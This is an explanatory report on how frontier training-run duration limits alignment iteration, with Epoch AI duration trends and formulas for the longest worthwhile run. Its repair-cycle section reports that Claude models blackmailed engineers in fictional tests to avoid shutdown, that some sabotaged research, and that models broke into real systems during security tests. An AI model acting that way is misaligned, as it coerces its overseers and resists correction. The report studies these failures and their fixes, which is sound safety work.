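# Growth in frontier training-run duration as a limit on alignment iteration

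## What a training run is and why alignment fixes depend on it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer trains it on a large cluster of chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its performance on some measure. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, from its start to the model it produces, including any restarts from saved states. Run duration is the calendar time this takes, which is weeks or months for frontier models. Duration differs from the amount of computation, because the same number of calculations can be done on many chips in a short time or on fewer chips over a longer time.

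*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alignment as "making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Much of this work is finding unwanted behaviour in a model and changing the training so that the next model lacks it. Some of these changes show their full effect only when the developer trains a frontier model again, so the length of a training run may limit how quickly alignment can improve.

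### The stages of training

Developers divide training into stages, though they disagree on the names. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, draws on the criteria of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which define a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. Most large language models go through roughly the following sequence.

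In pretraining, the first stage, a model starts with random parameters and learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. It trains on trillions of tokens from web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar sources. Mid-training follows, on a smaller and more selective dataset. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. For one openly documented model, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training, less than 2 percent as much. Together these stages produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training in how to behave as an assistant.

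Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks an answer or a second model trained to predict human preferences. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and it can be anything from an answer to one question to a long piece of work with tools. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), by the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that in one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, half of the software-engineering rollouts took more than 93 minutes.

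RL that relies on human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers commonly maximise the expected score minus β times a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model that entered the stage. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but gives the optimiser less freedom to raise the score. With or without this penalty, RL works on whatever tendencies the earlier stages left behind, which matters when a fault originates in pretraining.

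Post-training has also become more elaborate. In 2022 the standard recipe was fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then RL against that reward model. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models, each with its own RL, and then teaching a single final model to reproduce the skills of all of them. He also cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5 to 55 percent. These are shares of all the computation at two companies, so they are weak evidence of how long any single run lasts. But they are a reason not to assume that a fix takes little computation to test just because it is made in post-training.

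Throughout a run, the training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current state. Developers can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, start a branch from it with different data, or evaluate it as they would a finished model. The smaller version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with a checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens of pretraining, well over a thousand in all. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 17 of them, most from early in the run, to track how character traits form inside the model.

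Evaluation measures what a checkpoint can do and how it behaves, and developers can run it before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that the company generally evaluates several "snapshots" during training, and bases its final judgement of risk on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Developers can therefore find a fault while most of the run is still ahead.

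*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also gives an unusually clear timeline of the stages. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. This is far below frontier scale, the amount of computation that goes into the most capable models of the day, and the proportions at a large company may be quite different. The way the team rationed its attempts may carry over better. It worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then pretrained the large model once. It ran each of the shorter post-training stages several times. For supervised fine-tuning, it trained four versions side by side for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step), because theory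 gives little guidance on which rate will work.

### The repair cycle

Correcting an unwanted behaviour takes five steps. Someone notices the fault. Researchers then diagnose its cause, devise a fix, train a model with the fix and evaluate the result. The fix may be a change to the data, the rewards or the training method.

Anthropic has documented one full cycle of this process. In 2025, it ran an alignment assessment during a model family's training for the first time, on Claude 4. Among other problems, it found that the models would take harmful actions when working as agents. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

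Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer version of *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes of this behaviour: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training had a gap that left habits from pretraining in place. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, while the test scenarios had the model use tools. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a piece of science fiction. An experiment with a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model also supported this conclusion, because the training lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly and the improvement levelled off early.

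Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined temptations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they had the responses rewritten to include reasoning about values, it fell to about 3 percent. A far smaller dataset, in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, matched that result although it hardly resembles the tests.

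Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence of a real fix, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and that model scored close to zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not train the models after Haiku 4.5 on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence.

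Run duration affects the fourth step of this cycle, training with the fix. Researchers can diagnose a fault and compare candidate fixes on small or existing models, running many experiments at once. These steps may also be getting faster. In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to correct ten alignment failures in other models. It found a fix for each, and the methods also worked on models larger than those it had used. A full-scale test is slower because it requires trying the fix in a frontier-scale run of the relevant training stage and then evaluating the result. Faster work in the earlier steps doesn't shorten that run. If diagnosis and design speed up while runs stay the same length, training takes up a larger share of the cycle.

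How long a fix takes to test depends on which stage of training it changes. A new reward for RL needs a new RL run, which can start from the existing base model. A change to the pretraining data needs a new base model, and then enough post-training to show how the resulting assistant behaves, since an early benefit can wear off later. Anthropic tested whether this happens by giving copies of a small model different data before putting each through RL, and the copies that behaved better beforehand still did afterward. Fixes for the blackmail case were comparatively quick to test. The cause lay partly in pretraining, but researchers applied the experimental fixes to already pretrained models, so they could see whether the fixes helped without repeating pretraining, the longest stage.

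### Why the number of trials matters

Engineers in most fields learn by building something, seeing what goes wrong and building it again. The blackmail case suggests that alignment works similarly. Kutasov and colleagues first tried a sensible idea that did little, then were surprised by how well a less direct one worked. When theory is such a poor guide to which fix will work, progress depends on how many fixes developers can try and how closely the trials resemble real conditions.

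John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts this picture for ordinary problems but argues that it misses the dangerous ones. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he reasons that humanity probably survives if trial and error can handle alignment, so the cases that deserve attention are those where it fails. It fails when capabilities jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try. It also fails when nobody sees the fault. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. He thinks RL from human feedback has the same defect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded gasoline, for example, did damage that took decades of widespread use to show, so no laboratory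 trial would have revealed it.

Part of this objection resembles a problem developers already face. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without much reducing misbehaviour in general, which makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still difficult to reliably identify the most concerning behaviours before release.

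Max Harms, who has proposed training AI systems above all to accept correction, replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He agrees that careful iteration towards such a system would probably fail, and roughly estimates the chance of success at 11 percent, but he sees no proof that it must fail. The two disagree mainly about whether good behaviour under close observation is useful evidence of what goes on inside a model. Shorter training runs would allow more trials, which help with faults that evaluation can detect and that leave time for another attempt, but additional full-scale runs may not help with a fault that no test reveals.

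### The claim about run duration

In its strong form, the claim is that longer training runs mean fewer chances to correct a fault at frontier scale. If the time available before models become dangerous is fixed, and each full-scale test takes as long as a run, then every lengthening of runs removes some of the tests that would otherwise fit. The claim needs three things to be true:

- Frontier runs are getting longer.
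- Developers cannot easily shorten them.
- Tests on a smaller scale are no substitute for a full-scale run.

If training runs have stopped getting longer, their duration may still be a serious constraint, but it is not getting worse. If doubling the number of chips could halve a run's duration at little extra cost, a developer that cared enough about a fix could choose to pay for a shorter run and learn sooner whether the fix worked.

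The need for full-scale tests is harder to judge from the cases so far. Anthropic found its remedies for blackmail largely through modest fine-tuning experiments, which counts against that need. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 can support either side. In August its largest planned RL run was on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence that the model would behave. The company evidently expected to learn something about the large run from small ones, and it was waiting for that evidence before going ahead. But only the large run could show whether the evidence held at full scale.

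## How long frontier training runs last

The best evidence that frontier training runs have been getting longer comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. In 2025 it estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. The little that developers have disclosed in 2026 suggests that pretraining takes much less time than this trend predicts, and the largest developers publish almost nothing about how long their post-training takes.

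### The trend up to 2025

Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Of the frontier models released after 2020, 38 had a known or estimated training time. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes that training time grows by a constant percentage each year. To estimate the uncertainty, it used bootstrapping, refitting the line to many random samples drawn from the 38 models with repeats allowed. The 90 percent interval for annual growth was a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

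This interval measures how much the estimated trend depends on which of the 38 models happen to be in the sample. It doesn't account for models whose training duration is unknown. If companies that keep their training times secret train for longer or shorter periods than the others, the true trend could lie outside the interval.

Epoch AI has also published a higher figure in a breakdown of what drives the growth in training computation. It found that training time grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, with a range of 1.37 to 1.71 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That analysis starts in 2018 and appears to use the ten largest models at any time instead of the five largest. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch has given a lower figure, around 30 percent a year over a decade, for what Epoch calls notable models. This group is much broader because a model can be notable for its influence or results without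 being especially large. Emberson (2024) also reported an upward trend for that group in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*.

The estimates are compatible, given their ranges and the different models they cover, but the differences compound quickly. After five years, a two-month run would grow to about 7 months at 1.3 times a year, 11 months at 1.4 and 17 months at 1.53. The 1.4 estimate is the most relevant to alignment fixes because it covers only the largest models, where full-scale tests take place.

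Another Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, allows a rough check. It compares the computation that frontier models actually used with what their chips could have delivered in one year. Actual computation grew by 4.8 times a year and the one-year figure by 3.2 times. Dividing the first by the second suggests that duration grew by about 1.5 times a year. But only 19 of the 42 models had estimates of both computation and duration, and the interval around the 3.2 runs from 2.3 to 4.3, which is consistent with duration growing by anything from 1.1 to 2.1 times a year.

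### How much longer runs added to training computation

The computation used in a training run is the product of the number of chips, the theoretical speed of each chip, the share of that speed that training achieves (utilisation), and the time the chips run. Epoch AI estimated that each year the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, chip speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53.

Because these rates multiply, Epoch compared them by their logarithms, which add. The natural logarithms are about 0.52 for the number of chips, 0.34 for their speed and 0.43 for time, for a total of 1.29. Time therefore contributed a third of the growth since 2018, while the number of chips contributed about 41 percent and their speed about 27 percent.

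The breakdown is approximate. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's direct estimate for training computation is 4.17. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since a model may have a published chip count but no published duration. When it used only models with all three figures, the product was 4.27. Utilisation also seems to have grown about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for about 7 percent of the growth in computation. When Epoch restricted the sample to the five largest models, the share due to the number of chips rose from 40 to 48 percent, leaving less for the other two factors.

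Longer runs probably account for less than a third of the growth in training computation since 2020. Epoch AI repeats the one-third figure alongside the later estimates that duration grew by 1.4 times a year and computation by 4.8 times, but the same logarithmic method applied to those rates gives a share of about 21 percent. Most of the growth at the frontier since 2020 has come from more and better chips. If runs had stayed the same length while everything else continued, computation would still have grown by about 3.4 times a year.

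### Individual runs

Developers have published durations for some large models, though not always in days. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports that Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model for 1,200 hours on 6,144 chips and for 336 hours on 3,072. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out at 54 days. For Llama 3 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours in total and, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a cluster of up to about 16,000 chips.

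More recent figures come from smaller developers. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes the pretraining of a 398-billion-parameter model on Nvidia B300 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the time for each stage of a much smaller project. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives exact post-training times for the largest, with 375 billion parameters.

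| Model | Chips | Days | What the days cover | RL included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 for 50 days, 3,072 for 14 | 64 | Pretraining | No | Chowdhery and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | 78 or more | Chip-hours divided by the largest number of chips | No | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 54 | Pretraining | No | DeepSeek |
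| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1,024 GPUs | 56 | Start of training to evaluation of the reasoning model | Yes | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300 | Just over 30 | Pretraining | No | Arcee AI |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100 | About 41 | All stages, including 10 days of post-training | Not listed separately | *EngGPT2* |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | H200 | 13.3 | Post-training only | Yes, 4.7 days | *K2-Horizon* |

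Only PaLM and Llama 3 405B were among the largest runs of their day, so the table alone can't show whether frontier runs are getting longer. Those two runs fit Epoch AI's trend reasonably well. Epoch AI calculated that the trend would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, close to the point where it thinks longer runs stop making economic sense. Dividing by 1.4 for each earlier year gives about 47 days for a model published in April 2022, when PaLM came out, and about 100 days for July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3 405B. PaLM took somewhat longer than the trend implies, and Llama took somewhat less time.

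The figure for Llama is a minimum because dividing chip-hours by the size of the cluster assumes that every chip worked throughout the run. Sevilla's own figure for Llama 3 is up to 90 days. EngGPT2's pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours on at most 512 chips. The same calculation gives 19 days, but the developers report about 23 because they built up to 512 chips gradually.

EngGPT2 also shows that a stage's share of computation can be a poor guide to how long it takes. Mid-training and post-training together used about 6 percent of the chip-hours but took around 17 of the 41 days, because the developers ran them on far fewer chips. Post-training alone used less than 2 percent of the chip-hours but took about a quarter of the time. A developer with more chips to spare might have finished these stages sooner.

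Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because both teams used 2,048 chips. A rough measure of the work in pretraining is the number of tokens multiplied by the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Trinity has about 13 billion and trained on 17 trillion, according to its model card, Arcee AI's *Arcee Trinity Large*. By this measure, Trinity's pretraining was about 40 percent as much work, yet it took 55 percent as long, on newer chips. The run was therefore short mainly because the model took less work to train. Arcee AI could afford the machines for just over 30 days and chose a design with few active parameters partly so that training would finish in that time.

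### Whether runs were still lengthening in 2026

If the trend had continued, a typical frontier model published in April 2026 would have trained for about six months, and one published in December 2026 for seven and a half. Epoch AI hasn't published a new growth rate for duration that would test this. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that frontier training computation has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It attributes this growth to longer training, more chips and better chips, but doesn't give a separate rate for each. A single trend fitted to six years of data would also be slow to show a recent change.

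The clearest statement from a frontier developer suggests much shorter pretraining. In April 2026, Elon Musk said that pretraining the largest planned Grok model, with 10 trillion parameters, would take about two months. The run was planned for Colossus 2, which Epoch lists as the largest known AI data center, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. This was a chief executive's forecast for one stage of one model, so it deserves some caution. But two months is far less than six, even though the model would have about 20 times as many parameters as Grok 4.20, the company's model at the time. The later stages would have to take another four months to match the trend.

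Two months may not have been the shortest time possible, because the company was training seven models at Colossus 2 at once instead of using all its chips to finish one as fast as it could. Its plans for another model suggest that the later stages were short too. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reports that Musk announced in late May that a model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training. Supervised fine-tuning had already begun, RL was still to come, and he expected a public release within three weeks.

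Better hardware is one reason pretraining might have become shorter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, reports that GB200 and GB300 systems train two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, at about three times as many tokens per second as the older H100s, with the same number of chips or fewer. If nothing else changed, a 90-day run would take 30 days. However, the tests spread tokens evenly across the parts of the model, which real training only approximates, and the comparison between Trinity and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that real gains can be much smaller. More importantly, a developer with faster chips can train a larger model in the same time instead of finishing sooner, and competition decides which option developers choose.

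OpenAI also broke the pattern of ever-larger pretraining with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...*, the company focused on post-training because each extra dollar brought a better return there, but it couldn't quickly scale post-training up to the amount of compute GPT-4.5 had used. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

Pretraining has remained important since then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discusses a chart that OpenAI published in November 2026. It shows that OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, are still getting better at predicting held-out code. Raschka calls this rare transparency from a closed lab, but he notes that the chart plots the models by date and would have liked to see them plotted by training computation. Even that would not show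 how long the runs took.

Time saved in pretraining could have moved to RL. This is plausible because SemiAnalysis estimated a steep rise in the share of computation going to post-training and RL. That estimate isn't direct evidence, because EngGPT2 showed that computation and calendar time can be only loosely related.

Figures from open models suggest that post-training has become longer. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which would take its full cluster less than three hours, though the team probably used fewer chips for longer. Two years later, post-training took nearly two weeks for the largest K2-Horizon model, which has fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3. *K2-Horizon* reports that 8.6 of those days went to supervised fine-tuning and only 4.7 to RL.

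The team kept RL short by doing much of it in parallel. It trained five specialist models from the same starting point, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then averaged them into a single model in a few minutes. The 4.7 days measure the longest chain of steps that had to run one after another. Other developers use similar methods. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, trained nine specialists and then one final model to reproduce their skills. With enough chips, a developer can train specialists in parallel to greatly increase the computation in RL without adding much time, though this helps less when a single specialist's RL takes months.

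The best argument that runs are still getting longer comes from chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If training computation is still growing by a factor of 5 a year and runs have stopped lengthening, the clusters used for frontier runs must be growing much faster than the world's chip production. That is possible for a while if the leading developers devote a rising share of all chips to single runs, but Epoch AI points out that it can't continue indefinitely. Alternatively, growth in training computation may have slowed recently, which the long-term average would not show.

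Growth in pretraining time has probably stalled at some leading developers. Musk's forecast is the only direct evidence from a frontier company, but faster chips and the shift of effort to post-training also support this conclusion. It is unknown whether the whole process, from the start of pretraining to the finished model, is getting longer or shorter. The growth rate of 1.4 times a year describes the early 2020s well but is unreliable for forecasting later years.

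### What the durations leave out

Few developers disclose enough to improve these estimates. *What Carries Forward?* audited 41 open-weight or open-source releases and found that only two adequately documented how long development took. Some reports gave chip-hours without explaining the method or which stage they covered. Disclosure isn't steadily improving either, as scores for the documentation of pretraining fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in only six. DeepSeek, the source of one of the clearest figures in the table, dropped from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over successive models. The developers that document their runs best are seldom the ones training the largest models.

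Published figures also tend to cover only the runs that led to the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for each stage of the released model but excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Its 763 chip-hours for RL cover only the run that produced the released version. For one stage, the extension to longer texts, the total includes time spent starting up and recovering from failures, so even the figures for a single model don't all measure the same thing.

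*K2-Horizon* records in unusual detail the repeated work that adds time to a training run but that a count of the final model's training tokens leaves out. During pretraining, the K2 team returned the largest model to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in its training loss, the measure of its prediction error. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training. In the first of two pretraining phases, 69 percent of the jumps happened on branches that the team later abandoned, so they are not part of the final model's training history.

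The timeline also leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited for chips. These gaps aren't part of any training run, but they add to the time it takes to learn whether a fix worked. That time runs from the decision to try the fix to the evaluation of the result, and it may be considerably longer than the run.

It is also hard to say where one run ends and the next begins. Halfway through pretraining, the K2 team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide the size of each adjustment) and restarted the step count. The parameters carried over, so it makes sense to call this one run in two phases, though counting two runs would also be reasonable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that took about 2.3 percent of its initial parameters from its predecessor. Its developers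 later combined twelve specialist models into one. Adding up the time for all twelve would greatly exaggerate how long the developers waited, while timing only the final combination would leave out most of the work.

The usual focus on the final run also leaves out most of what a large developer does with its chips. Epoch AI's figures for a model's training computation cover only the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run took less. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, also from Epoch AI, reports from media accounts that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs and serving users. Many of those experiments would have tested changes before OpenAI committed to a long run.

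Epoch places each model on its trend by publication date, which can be a poor guide to when training ended. Pretraining for Trinity Large took about a month, but Arcee released a preview of the model while its RL was still under way. If more developers release models this way, a single duration for each model will be less informative, and separate durations for each stage will be more useful for estimating how long a fix takes to test.

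## The longest run worth doing when hardware and algorithms keep improving

Run duration can't keep growing by 1.4 times a year, because a developer that trains for too long falls behind rivals that start later. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve during a run, but the developer mostly commits to its chips and methods at the start. Beyond some length, it would get a better model by the same date if it waited and did a shorter run with newer chips and methods. In 2025 Epoch AI put this limit at about nine months, but newer estimates of how quickly algorithms improve suggest it could be closer to five. Developers usually stop well before the limit because they want to release the model.

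### The case for starting later

The idea is older than large AI models. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, considers a researcher with a fixed budget and a long calculation. The computing power that the budget buys doubles every 18 months. If the calculation is long enough, the researcher finishes sooner by waiting before buying a computer. For example, waiting 25 months leads to an earlier finish for any calculation that would take more than 40 months on a computer bought at the start.

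The critical length is the time computing power takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is 26 months. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which describes a cluster built to study the interiors of stars, therefore advises against starting any calculation that would take longer than 26 months on current technology. The cluster's own calculations were shorter than that, so its builders would have gained nothing by first waiting a year for faster computers.

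In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compares AI training to sequencing the human genome. As he recalls it, a project that had been running for years lost to one that started later with better technology. According to a reader's comment under an early copy of *The longest training run* (2022), the older project adopted the newer method, and both finished a first draft at about the same time. The difference matters for AI because a developer that can adopt improvements partway through a run loses less by starting early.

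### The basic calculation

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this reasoning into a formula. A developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by a deadline, T. It chooses a start time, S, buys the best chips available at that moment and uses them until T. Hardware price-performance, which is the computation that one dollar of chips delivers per unit of time, grows exponentially:

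H(t) = H₀ · e^(gt)

H₀ is the price-performance at time zero and g is the annual growth rate. The total computation the developer gets for each dollar is the price-performance of its chips multiplied by the time they run:

F(S) = H(S) · (T − S)

A later start increases the first factor and reduces the second. To find the best start time, Sevilla and colleagues differentiate F with respect to S:

dF/dS = H(S) · [g(T − S) − 1]

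This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is 1/g. If more time than that remains before the deadline, waiting increases the total, because each day of waiting improves the chips by a larger percentage than it shortens the run. If less time remains, waiting reduces the total.

The best run length depends only on the growth rate. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget, the current price of chips, the deadline, or the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves, as long as that share is constant. A developer with ten times as much money gets ten times as much computation, but its best run length is the same.

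Epoch had estimated that hardware price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a growth rate g of ln 2 / 2.46, or about 0.28 per year. The longest run worth doing would then last about 3.6 years. Frontier runs are much shorter than that, so improvements in chips can't be the main reason to keep them short.

### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

A developer that waits also gets better training methods, which need less computation to reach a given level of performance. To include this algorithmic progress, Sevilla and colleagues maximise effective compute, which counts the same computation as more when the methods are better. This multiplies F by a second exponential, so the two growth rates add. If hardware improves at rate h and algorithms at rate a, the best run length is 1/(h + a).

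The rate of algorithmic progress, a, comes from an older estimate that computer vision algorithms became 44 times more efficient over seven years. That gives ln 44 / 7, or 0.54 per year. Including this rate shortens the best run length from 3.6 years to 1.2.

Growing budgets are another reason to wait. The computation used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Subtracting 0.28 for better hardware leaves 1.03 for increased spending. A developer that waits for better hardware and a bigger budget should train for 9.1 months. If it also waits for better algorithms, it should train for 6.5 months.

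However, a developer may not need to delay the run to benefit from a growing budget. It can start with the money it has and buy more chips as more money comes in. With B(t) for the budget at time t, the total computation becomes:

F(S) = H(S) · B(S) · (T − S) + ∫ H(u) · B′(u) · (T − u) du

The first term is the output of the chips bought at the start. The integral, from S to T, adds the output of each later purchase, which has the price-performance of its date and runs until the deadline. If algorithms don't improve, the growth of the budget cancels out when Sevilla and colleagues differentiate this expression, and the best length is again 1/h, or 3.6 years.

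The budget matters again once algorithms improve. Epoch added this case to the article in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. The developer can add new chips during the run, but its training method stays as it was at the start. All the chips it buys later therefore run an increasingly outdated method, and the faster the budget grows, the more computation is affected. With b for the growth rate of the budget, the best length L satisfies:

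(1 + a/(b + h)) · hL + ab/(b + h)² · (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

No algebraic solution exists, but solving it numerically with the 2022 rates gives 10.2 months.

| What improves over time | Does the developer add chips during the run? | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
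| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

The article's introduction still says that developers who can't upgrade their hardware should train for less than three months. That figure comes from a calculation error that Epoch corrected in 2023, and the correct value is the 6.5 months in the table.

Sevilla and colleagues think that even the corrected figures are probably too high. Investors who are unsure about the future avoid tying up money in long projects, which favours shorter runs, as does technical trouble. According to Meta's log for its OPT model, the team could train for only a day or two at a time on 128 machines before something failed. Failures that slow a run by a constant percentage cancel out of the formula, so they don't affect the best length. If the risk of losing a whole run is constant over time, its annual rate adds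 to the growth rates and makes the best run shorter. Checkpoints make such a loss unlikely, so this effect is probably small.

### The estimate of 8.6 months

Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025 with newer growth rates. It estimated that algorithmic progress reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3 a year and that hardware price-performance improved by a factor of 1.35. The logarithms of these factors are 1.10 and 0.30:

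1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Both rates are uncertain. Epoch estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.25 to 1.47, which put the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months. It then sampled at random from this range and from the measured trend in training time to estimate when runs would reach the limit. The median date was May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

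Epoch left growing budgets out of this estimate because developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips during a run. The case it added in 2026 shows that budgets still matter when algorithms improve, so this reasoning doesn't fully hold. Epoch hasn't published that case with the 2025 rates, but its equation gives a limit of about 6.9 months using those rates and budgets that grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. Training time would have reached that length around September 2026 if it had kept growing at its earlier rate.

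The factor of 2.4 is the annual growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Varying their assumption about how long before a run developers acquire their chips changed the estimated costs by at most 10 percent and left the growth rate the same. But training costs are an imperfect measure of chip budgets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew by only 1.9 times a year. One reason for the gap is that longer runs use the same cluster for more time, so more of its cost counts towards a single model. The factor of 2.4 therefore includes some of the growth in duration that the calculation is supposed to limit.

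Using a growth factor of 1.9 instead raises the limit to about 7.2 months. Growth has been faster more recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, though this covers the whole company and much of it is unrelated to any one training run. Even a growth factor of 4 only lowers the limit to 6.2 months, so uncertainty about budgets doesn't change the result much.

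### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress changes the result much more, and estimates of it vary widely.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) indirectly supports Epoch's 2025 figure of 3 times a year. It tracked how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell for open models, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and found a remaining improvement of about 3 times a year. The support is indirect because the study measured the cost of running models, not of training them.

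*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found faster progress. The study combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then estimated how much computation a model needed to reach a given point on it. That requirement fell by a factor of about 6 a year among the most capable models of each period, and by a factor of about 9 among the models with the most efficient methods. Both figures depend on how much extra computation raises capability, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Llama models. The yearly factor for the most capable models ranged from 1 to 50, depending on which family they used.

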